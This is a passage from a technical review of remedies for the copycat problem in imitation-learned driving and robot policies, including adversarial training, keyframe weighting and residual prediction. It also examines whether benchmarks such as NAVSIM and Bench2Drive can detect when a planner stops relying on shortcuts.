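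On the Hopper robot, the adversary removed the excess information about the previous action from the code, even without the bottleneck. Wen and colleagues trained a new network to predict the previous action from the code and the current action. Its error was 0.00038 with ordinary cloning and 0.00597 with the adversary, about as high as when it used the current action alone (0.00500). The policy's error in predicting the expert's next action rose about tenfold, from 0.00089 to 0.00948, but its reward also rose, from 293 to 683. Adding the bottleneck brought the reward to 1,086. When the adversary did not receive the current action, the full method reached only 322 on Hopper, although it did just as well as before on the two-legged Walker2d.

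### Giving the green light extra weight

Another way to discourage copying is to make its rare mistakes expensive. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, first train a small network ψ to predict each action from the preceding actions alone. Its squared error on a frame,

APEₜ = (ψ(aₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₂, …) − aₜ)²,

is high when the expert does something that copying would miss. They call such frames keyframes. The policy then trains on the weighted sum

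Σ wₜ (π(õₜ) − aₜ)², with wₜ = f(APEₜ),

where õₜ is the observation history and f is a function that never decreases. In CARLA, the 10 per cent of frames with the highest error had a weight of 5, and all the others had a weight of 1.

They argue that cloning favours copying whenever the copying policy has a smaller total error than the policy that would drive best. In the traffic-light recording, the copying policy made one mistake and the policy that responded to the light made three. If frame 61, where copying fails, counts five times, the copying policy's total error rises to 5, while the other's stays at 3, provided its mistakes fall in ordinary frames. But some policies trained with very large weights on keyframes could not even stay in their lane, because ordinary driving counted for so little in training.

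### Predicting the change instead of the action

Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, divide the policy into two networks. A memory network receives the history and learns to predict the change in the expert's action, rₜ = aₜ − aₜ₋₁. The policy network receives the current frame and a feature mₜ from inside the memory network, and predicts aₜ. A stop-gradient blocks the training signal between the two, so the policy network's errors don't alter the memory network.

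The aim is for mₜ to contain what the history reveals about the current action beyond what the previous action already reveals. In information theory, this quantity is the conditional mutual information I(mₜ; aₜ | aₜ₋₁). It is hard to optimise directly, so Chuang and colleagues use a lower bound. If aₜ₋₁ is known, then knowing aₜ is equivalent to knowing rₜ, and therefore

I(mₜ; aₜ | aₜ₋₁) = I(mₜ; rₜ | aₜ₋₁)
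= H(rₜ | aₜ₋₁) − H(rₜ | mₜ, aₜ₋₁)
≥ H(rₜ | aₜ₋₁) − H(rₜ | mₜ).

The inequality holds because removing knowledge of the previous action cannot reduce uncertainty about the change. The term H(rₜ | aₜ₋₁) depends only on the expert's data, so raising the bound means lowering H(rₜ | mₜ), that is, predicting the change in action from mₜ as accurately as possible.

Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that their objective does not guarantee that mₜ excludes the previous action, aₜ₋₁. Storing aₜ₋₁ in mₜ can even tighten the bound, because the two sides differ by I(rₜ; aₜ₋₁ | mₜ), the information about the change in action that aₜ₋₁ provides beyond mₜ. At a green light, for example, the previous action helps predict the right change, which is large if the car was braking and zero if it was already accelerating. Whether the method removes the shortcut therefore has to be tested in experiments.

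### From joint positions to images to traffic

In Wen and colleagues' original experiments, the robot policies received joint positions at two successive moments. Later experiments used images of the robot instead. The table shows how the methods performed on both versions of Walker2d and on NoCrash, a driving benchmark in the CARLA simulator. The joint-position results come from the adversary and keyframe papers, and the image and CARLA results come from Chuang and colleagues. The CARLA column gives the number of successes in 100 attempts in dense traffic, in the town and weather conditions used for training. For comparison, the table includes DAgger, which can query the expert during training.

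| Method | Walker2d reward, joint positions | Walker2d reward, images | CARLA successes, dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, one frame | 363 | 481 | 13.1 |
| Cloning with history | 592 | 614 | 34.1 |
| History dropout | 283 | 594 | 35.6 |
| Adversary | 1,296 | 534 | 31.2 |
| Keyframe weighting | 1,460 | 769 | 41.9 |
| Residual prediction | not reported | 800 | 52.0 |
| DAgger | 2,170 | 699 | 42.7 |

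The adversary stopped helping within robot control, when the policies received images instead of joint positions. On Hopper, it raised the reward from 293 to 1,086 with joint positions but left it almost unchanged with images, at 735 compared with 740. On HalfCheetah, it raised the reward from 820 to 1,250 with joint positions but lowered it from 615 to 270 with images. The policies had the same number of demonstrations and the same two time steps in both versions, so neither a longer history nor the demands of traffic can explain the difference.

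A remedy's success on a robot carried over to CARLA only if the robot policy also worked from images. On all three image-based robots, keyframe weighting, residual prediction and DAgger earned more reward than cloning with history, while dropout and the adversary did not. The same three remedies beat cloning with history in CARLA's dense traffic. The adversary again did not, and dropout's lead of 1.5 successes is well within the variation between training runs.

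### Why did the adversary fail on images?

Chuang and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of adversarial training on large and complex inputs, as the earlier keyframe paper does. Neither paper tests this explanation. The adversary may, for example, become too weak to find the previous action in the code. The action could still be there in a form that the decoder can use, so copying would remain possible.

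Another possibility is that the adversary made the encoder remove useful information along with the previous action. On Hopper, a new network tried to recover the previous action from the encoder's code. The same check could distinguish between these explanations, but neither paper reports it for the adversary on images. The adversary's weight α may be a clue. It was 2 for every robot with joint positions, but 0.1 for Hopper and 0.5 for HalfCheetah in the tuned image versions. If the errors were on similar scales, the tuned versions were closer to plain cloning.

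A careless reimplementation is an unlikely explanation, because Chuan Wen was a lead author of the adversary, keyframe and residual papers, and the adversary paper described its own improvement on images as "not significant yet". The adversary also didn't clearly make driving worse. It scored slightly higher than cloning with history in Wen and colleagues' keyframe experiments without a speed input (27.4 successes compared with 25.7) and slightly lower in Chuang and colleagues' experiments, but both differences are small compared with the spread between runs.

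### Fewer stalls, and sometimes more crashes

How the attempts ended is more informative than how many succeeded. The next table breaks down the same 100 attempts in dense traffic by outcome, then gives the successes in the second town. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Method | Successes | Collisions | Timeouts | Successes, second town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, one frame | 13.1 ± 1.8 | 76.4 | 11.1 | 2.0 |
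| Cloning with history | 34.1 ± 7.5 | 30.2 | 36.1 | 15.3 |
| History dropout | 35.6 ± 3.5 | 45.3 | 20.3 | 11.3 |
| Adversary | 31.2 ± 5.2 | 34.4 | 35.3 | 8.3 |
| Keyframe weighting | 41.9 ± 6.2 | 33.9 | 24.8 | 16.3 |
| Residual prediction | 52.0 ± 2.3 | 25.0 | 23.3 | 25.7 |
| DAgger | 42.7 ± 5.7 | 35.0 | 23.0 | 12.0 |

Dropout cut timeouts by about 16 but added about 15 collisions. It reduced the inertia problem without improving the driving overall, which a test of inertia alone would have missed. The collisions may have increased because a policy trained on incomplete histories had learned less about how other vehicles move.

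Of residual prediction's 18 additional successes, about 13 correspond to fewer timeouts and 5 to fewer collisions. Its cars also responded better to traffic lights. The light was green on 66.3 per cent of their passes through junctions, compared with 30.6 per cent for cloning with history and 42.1 per cent for keyframe weighting. One would expect this improvement if the remedy had weakened copying.

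The keyframe paper gives more direct evidence that the model improved on the right frames. When the model had a speed input, keyframe weighting reduced the held-out error on keyframes from 0.048 to 0.037, while the error on other frames rose from 0.010 to 0.013. Driving improved even though overall prediction became slightly worse. Three other weighting schemes did worse than unweighted cloning with history, which completed 33.0 per cent of attempts. Those that emphasised statistical breaks in the data, rare actions and frames with high training error completed 28.7, 20.3 and 3.0 per cent respectively.

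DAgger's result in CARLA is surprisingly modest, since it was the only method that could query an expert about situations the policy itself had created. On Walker2d with joint positions, 1,000 queries brought the reward to 2,170, close to the expert's 2,428. In CARLA, the expert program answered 150,000 queries, equivalent to only about 4 per cent of the time steps in 100 hours of recordings. In the keyframe experiments with speed, DAgger's cars drove faster than those trained by cloning with history (18.5 km/h versus 11.8 km/h) but collided more often (60 versus 52 times in 100 attempts). More queries might have helped, but neither paper tested a larger number in CARLA.

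### Freezing the past

Chuang and colleagues also measured how much the model relied on past frames by changing them. They took recorded situations in which the car was moving and the model chose to keep driving, and replaced every past frame with a copy of the current one. This made the car appear to have been standing still, without changing the current view of the road. A policy that copies its past actions should then stop, because the identical frames indicate that its last action was to stop. An expert would pull away if the road ahead were clear.

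Given a false history, cloning with history switched its decision to a stop in 40.88 per cent of cases, compared with 22.96 per cent with keyframe weighting and 16.18 per cent with residual prediction. The models less affected by the false history also completed more attempts, which is some evidence that the driving improved because the models relied less on history.

A policy can score low on this test and still drive badly. One that receives only the current frame would score zero, because nothing in its input changes, yet it completed only 13.1% of its attempts. Freezing the frames also makes every other vehicle appear to have stopped, so some of the changed decisions may be reactions to the traffic. Chuang and colleagues did not apply the test to dropout or the adversary, so it is unclear whether the adversary failed to reduce copying in CARLA or reduced it without any benefit.

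They also measured how accurately a small network could recover the previous action from each model's internal features. The error was 0.0483 for cloning with history, 0.0504 for keyframe weighting and 0.0750 for residual prediction. Residual prediction's memory feature therefore contained less information about the previous action, despite the weakness in the theory.

Another experiment casts doubt on whether this was the main reason for the better driving. Chuang and colleagues retrained the model with the memory network predicting the previous action itself, which should have filled mₜ with the same information the method is meant to exclude. The model still completed 47.0 ± 5.1 attempts, more than any rival method, and kept about 13 of the 18 additional successes.

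Much of the benefit may therefore come from the architecture. The policy network sees only the current frame and a summary of the past, so it cannot itself extract a shortcut from the old frames. In a model without a speedometer, a compact record of the previous action may also help by giving a rough indication of speed. Extra capacity does not explain the benefit, since a two-network version of plain cloning completed only 23.7 attempts. But both of its networks received the full history, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of restricting the policy network's view.

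### What happens when the car has a speedometer?

Chuang and colleagues set the speed input to zero for every method so that the history would matter. Cloning with history completed 34.1 attempts, while cloning from one frame completed only 13.1. The comparison therefore didn't show the usual symptom of copying, which is that cloning does worse with history than without it. History was already helping, and the remedies made better use of it.

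The keyframe paper is more informative here because it includes both conditions. These are its success rates in dense traffic:

| Method | With speed input | Without speed input |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, one frame | 42.7 ± 8.7 | 9.2 ± 2.4 |
| Cloning with history | 33.0 ± 4.2 | 25.7 ± 1.0 |
| Keyframe weighting | 43.4 ± 0.8 | 36.8 ± 5.8 |

When the model also received the car's speed, adding past frames made its driving worse, and keyframe weighting recovered the lost performance. But the result was no better than using a single frame with no remedy, apart from somewhat fewer collisions (43 compared with 48). Wen and colleagues suggest that the car's own speed is most of what past frames can add in this benchmark, where the training data come largely from light traffic. They call for a test with less predictable road users, in which remembering several frames would be useful.

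Real cars have speedometers, and many current planners receive ego status, so the comparison with a speed input is the closer precedent for them. Chuang and colleagues did not run residual prediction in that comparison. Their experiment without a speed input also removed the cue that Codevilla and colleagues had originally blamed for inertia, a speed reading of zero. The two papers studied related shortcuts, but a remedy that keeps a model from inferring past actions from old frames may not stop it from misusing a speed reading.

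Each method had only three training seeds, so the evidence for the smaller gains is limited. If the ± figures describe the variation between the three resulting policies, residual prediction's lead over cloning with history is about four standard errors, while the leads of DAgger and keyframe weighting are each about one and a half. The evidence for keyframe weighting is stronger than this suggests, because it gained 8, 10 and 11 successes in three separate comparisons across the two papers. But in the second town, its lead in dense traffic shrank to a single success, and only residual prediction kept a clear advantage.

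All these models also drove poorly by the standards of their time. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that other methods already did better in CARLA, and say they chose Codevilla and colleagues' model because earlier work on copying had used it. They expected their technique to help stronger models too, but did not test this. Even their best version failed almost half of its attempts in the town where it had trained. A remedy may have more to correct in such a model than in one that already responds more closely to the road.

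### Selecting causes in CARLA

In *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) applied the older idea of selecting causal inputs in the same simulator. They considered de Haan and colleagues' graph search too resource-intensive for driving, so they looked for causes in the recordings instead. Their model compresses an overhead picture of the surrounding vehicles into 128 numbers. It then applies a Granger causality test, keeping each number whose past values improve the prediction of the car's speed.

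Two of the 128 numbers passed, and both were related to the vehicles in front. A small network predicts a target speed from the last three values of these two numbers. A separate imitation model supplies the path, and a controller compares the target speed with the actual speed to choose between throttle and brake. The speed reading therefore affects how the car reaches its target speed but not what the target is.

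In 100 tasks in CARLA's first town, Samsami and colleagues' car became stuck in 6 per cent, compared with 40 and 42 per cent for two existing planners. Collisions ended 14 per cent of its tasks, compared with 25 and 35 per cent of theirs. But when the researchers skipped the causal selection and used all 128 numbers, the car became stuck in only 4 per cent of tasks, and the combined rate of getting stuck or colliding rose only from 20 to 22 per cent. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from other parts of the design. Selection helped more when they adapted the speed predictor to a new town with just 100 examples. The failure rate was then 29 per cent with selection and 38 per cent without it.

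The test also does not establish that changing a signal would change the car's speed. A signal passes if it helps to predict speed, provided the analysis includes everything else that could influence speed. Samsami and colleagues assume that it does, although they left out traffic lights, reasoning that there was usually another car in front at a junction.

### After NoCrash

Priming, a later remedy for copying that was also tested in CARLA, gives the network a rough estimate of the answer as an additional input. For driving, the estimate can come from the most recent frames, so the network can make a good prediction more easily than by inferring past actions. Wen, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, report that priming worked significantly better than several popular alternatives on both robot control and CARLA.

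The papers that introduced these methods predate Bench2Drive and NAVSIM, so they contain no results on either. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) presents a new closed-loop simulator, a causal benchmark and a baseline that combines imitation with reinforcement learning, and it cites both the adversary and residual prediction. It is unclear whether anyone has run the adversary, keyframe weighting or residual prediction on a current benchmark. Later use is best documented for the oldest method, ChauffeurNet's dropout. Researchers have tested a related method, which hides parts of the car's own state during training, on the nuPlan benchmark's recorded city traffic.

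## Can current driving benchmarks register the removal of a shortcut?

A remedy can weaken a planner's reliance on a shortcut without affecting its benchmark score, because the score changes only if the test contains enough scenes in which the shortcut misleads. Researchers can check for such scenes by testing a model that cannot see the traffic. If it scores almost as well as a model with cameras, responding to other road users adds little to the benchmark score. Löwens and colleagues tested a planner that drives from stored views of the road instead of live images. It came within three points of its counterpart that used live images on NAVSIM, but its driving score on Bench2Drive was 43 per cent lower.

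### What each benchmark runs and scores

The benchmarks differ mainly in what happens after the planner has chosen a path.

| Benchmark | What the planner receives | What happens next | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Recorded sensor data | Comparison with the human driver's path | Distance from that path (L2 error), collision rate |
| nuPlan, open loop | Exact map and positions of road users | Comparison with the human path over 8 seconds | Open-loop score |
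| nuPlan, closed loop | The same | 15 seconds of driving among replayed or rule-driven vehicles | Closed-loop score |
| NAVSIM v1 | Recorded sensor data and ego status | 4-second simulation of one fixed plan, with replayed traffic | PDMS |
| NAVSIM v2 | The same, plus rendered views from nearby positions | Two rounds of 4-second plans, with vehicles that react | Extended PDMS (EPDMS) |
| Bench2Drive | Simulated sensors in CARLA | Complete drives on 220 short routes, with traffic that reacts | Driving score, success rate |
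| HUGSIM | Views rendered from reconstructed scenes | A new plan every quarter of a second | HD-Score |
| RealEngine | Rendered views of NAVSIM scenes | Short drives, some with inserted road users | PDMS |
| Waymo's end-to-end set (WOD-E2E) | Recordings of rare situations from eight cameras | Comparison with paths that human raters preferred | Rater Feedback Score |

nuScenes and WOD-E2E are open-loop, but Guan and colleagues note that WOD-E2E's raters can reward a safe path the human driver did not take. nuPlan's closed-loop score combines safety margins, progress, speed and comfort. A collision that is the planner's fault usually reduces the scenario's score to zero, and a car that makes no progress loses most of its points.

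Bench2Drive has five routes for each of 44 kinds of traffic situation. Its driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction and averaged over routes. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists factors of 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route after hitting one vehicle and running one red light therefore scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. That route would count as a failure in the success rate, which *DriveDPO* (2025) defines as the share of routes finished on time without a violation.

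CARLA's rules also multiply the score by 0.7 each time the car drives too slowly. The usual Bench2Drive protocol instead reports speed as a separate "efficiency" figure and allows more time. The planner Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 under CARLA's rules and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's. Under Bench2Drive's rules, a remedy that makes a hesitant car set off sooner could therefore improve its efficiency without raising its driving score, if the car would have finished the route anyway.

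### Scoring a green light on NAVSIM

The paper that introduced the benchmark, *NAVSIM* (2024), defines the score for one scene as

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12.

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car hits a road user through its own fault, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and otherwise 1.
- DAC (drivable-area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road and otherwise 1.
- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered, as a share of what a rule-based planner with perfect information could safely have covered.
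- TTC (time to collision) falls from 1 to 0 if the car comes too close to a collision at its current speed and heading.
- C (comfort) is 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within set limits.

Suppose a light has just turned green and the reference planner could cover 20 metres in the next four seconds. A planner that copies its last action stays still, and nobody comes near it. Its progress is 0 and its other subscores are 1, so it scores (0 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.583. A planner that pulls away a little late and covers 15 metres scores (3.75 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.896. A planner that pulls away promptly but hits a pedestrian scores 0.

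NAVSIM can thus register the copying mistake, which lowers the score in this scene by about 42 points out of 100. But the published score is an average over some 12,000 scenes, so a remedy that corrected this mistake in one scene out of every hundred would raise the average by about 0.42 points. Changing the random seed alone can shift the score by more than that. TransFuser, an established planner that uses cameras and a laser scanner, scored 83.3, 84.0 and 84.4 in three runs that differed only in their random seed.

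The published subscores cannot replace the scene-by-scene results. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against applying the formula to averages. For example, if a car drives one scene perfectly but hits a vehicle and makes no progress in another, its true average score is 0.5, but applying the formula to the averaged subscores could give as little as 0.29.

NAVSIM's choice of scenes helps to expose copying. It excludes scenes in which simply holding speed and heading scored above 0.8, along with those in which the human driver scored below 0.8. Holding speed and heading scored 79 per cent on the unfiltered recordings but 22 per cent on the remaining scenes. The filter removes scenes of a car waiting at a red light, where standing still is correct, but keeps the moment when the light turns green, where standing still earns only 0.583. Its effect on the test set is roughly similar to that of keyframe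 weighting on training. However, version 1 has no penalty for running a red light, so a remedy that improved responses to signals would affect the score only indirectly.

### Good scores without a camera

NAVSIM's designers added the filter because models without cameras had done well on older benchmarks. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) introduced AD-MLP, a small network that receives the car's past path, speed and similar readings but no images or laser data. Its average L2 error on nuScenes was about 20 per cent lower than that of planners with perception, although those planners had lower collision rates. Ego-MLP, from *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, used only the car's current ego status and still achieved competitive errors.

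About three quarters of nuScenes scenes show simple straight driving, in which continuing the current motion is nearly always right. Many planners also received a navigation command derived from the end of the human driver's path, which revealed part of the answer. On such a test, a remedy that reduced reliance on the car's own motion could easily worsen the score. On Bench2Drive, AD-MLP finished no route without an infraction and had a driving score of 18.1.

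Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, built a similar probe for nuPlan. Their PDM-Open is a small network that receives the car's motion and the centreline of the lane it should follow for the next 120 metres, with no information about other road users. They trained it with four sets of inputs:

| Inputs | Open-loop score | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reacting traffic |
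|---|---|---|---|
| Current motion | 69 | 50 | 51 |
| Current motion and past two seconds | 72 | 34 | 38 |
| Current motion and centreline | 85 | 53 | 54 |
| All three | 86 | 50 | 54 |

The full version had the best open-loop score of any planner tested, including several that modelled the surrounding traffic in detail. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that simulates 15 candidate paths and picks the best, showed the opposite pattern. It scored 42 in open loop and 92 to 93 in closed loop.

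The table also shows the pattern that Wang and Devin's team found in Grand Theft Auto V. Adding two seconds of history to the current motion raised the open-loop score by 3 points and cut the closed-loop scores by 13 and 16. Removing a misleading input can therefore raise closed-loop nuPlan scores while lowering the open-loop score. The size of the effect depends on the model's other inputs. Once the model had the centreline, removing the history gained at most 3 points.

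Unlike on nuScenes, a network given only ego status did poorly on NAVSIM, scoring 65.6 against TransFuser's 84.0. Removing speed and acceleration from TransFuser, while keeping the navigation command, lowered its score by 1.5 to 2.6 points, depending on which seed of the full model is used for comparison. *NAVSIM* concludes that TransFuser uses these readings but does not rely purely on them. But ego status is only one kind of information a model can have without seeing the traffic.

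### Driving on memories of the road

Löwens and colleagues replaced a planner's live camera images with features stored on earlier drives past the same spot. This gave the planner only information that stays much the same from one drive to the next, such as lanes, kerbs, crossings and the usual level of traffic. It had no information about the current positions of other road users or the colour of traffic lights.

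They started from DrivoR, a camera planner that *Driving on Registers* (2026) introduced. An image encoder compresses one set of camera views into 64 lists of numbers, called tokens. One decoder uses these tokens and the ego status to propose paths, another scores the proposals, and DrivoR follows the path with the highest score. The altered version, MemoryDrivoR, works in four steps:

1. The frozen image encoder processes the training drives. A memory bank stores the resulting tokens with the position and heading at which the car recorded each view.
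2. At test time, the system looks up as many as ten stored views within 20 metres of the car's current position, with no more than one from any single drive.
3. It works out where each view lies relative to the car, adds this information to the tokens, and compresses each view from 64 tokens to 8.
4. The planner receives these tokens in place of the live ones and otherwise works as before.

Most of the retrieved views came from drives several weeks before or after the test scene. They contain traces of traffic from those drives, but the compression step learned to discard some of these traces. The researchers trained decoders to recover a map and the positions of road users from the tokens. Compression reduced precision only from 49.7 to 49.1 for the map, but from 10.9 to 7.9 for road users.

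A control received neither camera input nor memories, so it planned from ego status alone. All three versions share the planner design and the ego status, so this is close to a same-backbone comparison of planner inputs.

| Test | Cameras | Memories | Ego status only |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM v1, PDMS | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| NAVSIM v2, EPDMS | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| Bench2Drive, driving score | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |
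| Bench2Drive, success rate (%) | 30.5 | 9.5 | 2.4 |
| RealEngine, open loop | 86.6 | 87.1 | 65.6 |
| RealEngine, closed loop | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| RealEngine, inserted road users | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| RealEngine, two copies of the planner | 63.9 | 43.4 | 51.9 |
| HUGSIM, HD-Score | 36.4 | 32.2 | 29.1 |

On NAVSIM v1, the planner lost 20.8 points without its cameras, and memories recovered 18.2 of them. With a single stored view, it scored 89.8. With a detailed map instead of memories, it scored 86.6 on v1 and 40.8 on v2, so most of the benefit comes from road layout. Löwens and colleagues think memories did better than the map because they also indicate how crowded a place tends to be.

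RealEngine provides the clearest contrast because all its tests use NAVSIM scenes. In open loop, the memory planner did slightly better than the camera planner. When it had to replan as it drove, it scored 16 points lower than the camera planner. With road users inserted into the scene, it scored 26 points lower and did worse than the planner given only ego status. Its memory of the road probably made it more likely to keep driving towards a vehicle it could not see. These tests are small, with 14 scenes for ordinary driving, 21 with inserted road users and 28 with two copies of the planner. A single test with inserted road users can change the average by almost five points.

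The gap between the memory planner and the camera planner can be small even in closed-loop driving. On HUGSIM, the memory planner scored only 4.2 points less than the camera planner, even though some of its drives lasted 56 seconds. Löwens and colleagues attribute the small gap to the scenes, since the 87 scenarios they used come from 12 mostly straight routes. On the 12 easy scenarios the two planners scored 83.6 and 84.6, but on the 19 hard ones the memory planner scored 17.1 and the camera planner 32.0.

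### How a planner avoids traffic it cannot see

On NAVSIM v1, the memory planner avoided at-fault collisions almost as well as the camera planner, with subscores of 98.3 and 99.0 respectively. It did so partly by driving cautiously, especially where its memories suggested dense traffic, since a slower car meets fewer road users in four seconds. It scored substantially lower only on progress, at 86.0 compared with 90.0.

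Ego status also revealed part of the answer. When the human driver had already begun to brake for a red light or a pedestrian crossing, the recorded speed and acceleration showed it. The planner then used its memory of a crossing ahead to keep braking. This resembles relying on the brake lamp on the dashboard, except that the planner combines speed and acceleration with knowledge of the road. NAVSIM's filter cannot remove such scenes, because holding a constant speed fails in them.

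Every Bench2Drive route starts from a standstill, so the first speed reading gives the planner no information. Later readings reflect the planner's own driving instead of an expert's. The memory planner trailed the camera planner most where one would expect current traffic to matter. Its driving score was 36 points lower on routes with pedestrians and cyclists, 34 lower with sudden obstacles and cars cutting in, and 33 lower at junctions with traffic control, compared with 11 lower on merging and lane changes. It completed all five routes in which a vehicle joins a motorway ahead, because always slowing down at the slip road was enough.

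NAVSIM showed no such pattern. The memory planner's largest deficit on version 1 was 2.7 points, in scenes with a vehicle in front. It did slightly better than the camera planner in scenes where other vehicles merged.

Camera planners may also score highly because they have memorised the test locations, since both benchmarks train and test in many of the same places. Löwens and colleagues checked this by retraining DrivoR without any data from Pittsburgh and testing it only there. Its NAVSIM v2 score rose from 39.0 to 42.7. Leaving two towns out of the Bench2Drive training data barely changed the driving score in those towns, from 61.0 to 61.2. Memorised locations are therefore unlikely to explain DrivoR's results. The check does not weaken the main finding, because the cameras still show the road layout in an unfamiliar city.

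### How much room does this leave for a remedy?

The memory results suggest that a camera planner could score about 91 on NAVSIM v1 even if a shortcut made it ignore traffic, as long as it made full use of the road layout. A remedy that made it as responsive to traffic as DrivoR would add roughly 2.6 points. There is also little room for improvement beyond that, since human drivers score 94.8 and *Driving on Registers* reports 94.6 for a version of DrivoR trained on extra simulated data.

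A weaker planner has more room to improve, but its gains are harder to interpret. Even a large rise, such as from 84 to 91, could come entirely from better use of the road layout. The remedy's designers would need to show separately that the planner had become more responsive to traffic, for example by altering single elements of a scene.

Bench2Drive's gap of 26.3 points is ten times as wide as NAVSIM's, but its results also vary more. Wang and colleagues put the variation between runs of the same model at about 5 points, while TransFuser's standard deviation on NAVSIM was 0.56. The gap is about five times the variation on both benchmarks. If a remedy recovered a quarter of the gap and researchers trained each version of the planner with three seeds, the gain would be about 1.4 standard errors on NAVSIM and 1.6 on Bench2Drive, too small to be convincing on either. These estimates assume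 that DrivoR varies as much as TransFuser and that the 5 points are a standard deviation.

Bench2Drive is therefore more useful for showing where a gain came from than for detecting a small one. A remedy that makes a planner respond to pedestrians and signals should help most on the routes where the memory planner failed. On NAVSIM, the memory planner's results hardly differ between types of scene, so they give no similar indication of where a remedy should help most.

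NAVSIM has more room for a remedy aimed at a different shortcut, in which a planner relies on its speed and ignores the shape of the road. Correcting this could gain many points, since DrivoR scored 20.8 points more with cameras than with ego status alone. Using the road layout is also a legitimate way to drive, as people do on streets they know well. The memory results don't show that DrivoR itself ignores traffic, only that it would lose few points on NAVSIM if it did. Löwens and colleagues add that a model could do better than their planner without seeing the current scene, so the true gap between planning with and without that view may be smaller still.

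### Rendering the views a car might reach

NAVSIM v1 tests a planner only from positions where a human driver had put the car, a weakness that version 2 addresses. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) present a two-stage test that approximates closed-loop driving without running a camera simulator during the evaluation. They say it can evaluate both whether a planner recovers from errors and whether a remedy reduces causal confusion.

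In the first stage, the planner makes a four-second plan from a recorded scene, as before. The designers have already rendered views from other positions the car might reach by then, spaced half a metre apart sideways and five metres apart along the road. In the second stage, the planner makes a new plan from each of these views. The score for view *i*, s₂ⁱ, has the weight

wⁱ = exp(−‖xⁱ − x̂‖² / 2σ²), with σ² = 0.1,

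where xⁱ is the position of the view and x̂ is where the first plan ended. With distances in metres, a view exactly at the end point has a weight of 1, one half a metre away 0.29, and one a metre away 0.007. The weighted average of the second-stage scores then multiplies the first-stage score. A planner that does well at first but cannot continue from where it ends up therefore scores poorly.

The score for each stage, EPDMS, extends the version 1 formula. It adds penalties for driving in the wrong direction and running red lights, and it adds lane keeping and two more comfort measures to the weighted average. A violation does not count if the human driver also committed it in the same scene.

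Cao and colleagues ran 83 planners through both their two-stage test and eight-second closed-loop drives in nuPlan to check whether the test predicts closed-loop driving. The two-stage scores correlated with the closed-loop scores at r = 0.89, accounting for about 80 per cent of their variation. A single-stage test reached r = 0.83, accounting for about 70 per cent. The two-stage test needed an average of 13 plans per scene, compared with 80 for the closed-loop drive.

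This is good evidence that the score ranks planners sensibly, but weaker evidence about shortcuts in camera planners. All 83 planners received exact maps and the exact positions of other road users, because nuPlan provides no camera images. Some followed simple rules, such as holding a constant speed, so the range of ability was wide. Cao and colleagues also had to leave out traffic lights, lane keeping and one comfort measure, because nuPlan's closed-loop score does not support them.

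The second stage puts planners in less familiar positions. LTF, a camera planner, scored 62.3 on real first-stage views and 61.0 on rendered copies of them, but only 44.2 on views from the new positions. Most of the drop therefore came from the change of position rather than the rendering.

But the motion history supplied with each rendered view comes from human driving data, and the designers rejected histories that differed much from the expert's in speed, acceleration or heading. The planner's own past actions never enter its later inputs, so a car that wrongly stayed at a green light in the first stage cannot copy its own standstill in the second. This may be why the memory planner, which depends on motion history, lost only 1.7 points on NAVSIM v2. That comparison uses Löwens and colleagues' own DrivoR result of 46.7. The public leaderboard listed DrivoR at 54.5 in March 2026, so the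 memory planner trails the best camera planners by more than 1.7 points.

### Leading on NAVSIM, mediocre on Bench2Drive

DrivoR ranks near the top of NAVSIM v1, but its Bench2Drive driving score is 61.0, far below the 85.9 of SimLingo, a planner that combines images and language. DrivoR's developers had not tested it on Bench2Drive, so Löwens and colleagues reimplemented it, and some of the shortfall may come from how they trained it.

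Wang and colleagues compared published results for eight planners with scores on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. The rank correlation between PDMS, the overall NAVSIM score, and the Bench2Drive driving score was 0.90. The older L2 error had a much weaker correlation with the driving score, −0.36 in a separate set of seven planners, which was not statistically significant. Progress was the NAVSIM subscore that best predicted the driving score, with a correlation of 0.83. The collision subscore's correlation was only 0.45, partly because nearly all the planners scored 98 or more on it.

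The comparison includes so few planners that one more can change the result. Adding DrivoR's scores of 93.7 and 61.0 as a ninth pair lowers the rank correlation to about 0.58. Wang and colleagues might well exclude DrivoR, since they left out planners whose set-up differed between the benchmarks.

Their own sample has a milder exception in SafeDrive, which ranked third on NAVSIM, with the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but fifth on Bench2Drive. They attribute the lower rank to excessive caution, because they say Bench2Drive penalizes slow driving. This explanation is doubtful, since by their own account the protocol used for these figures reports slow driving separately from the driving score. Caution could still have lowered the score by keeping SafeDrive from finishing some routes.

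The eight planners also differ in their image encoders, sensors and training data. Wang and colleagues stress that a correlation across such different designs need not hold within one design and could be stronger or weaker there. Testing a remedy on a single backbone depends on the relationship within one design, but their data include no within-design comparisons.

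## Do remedies that direct a model's attention, first tested on Atari games, help in driving?

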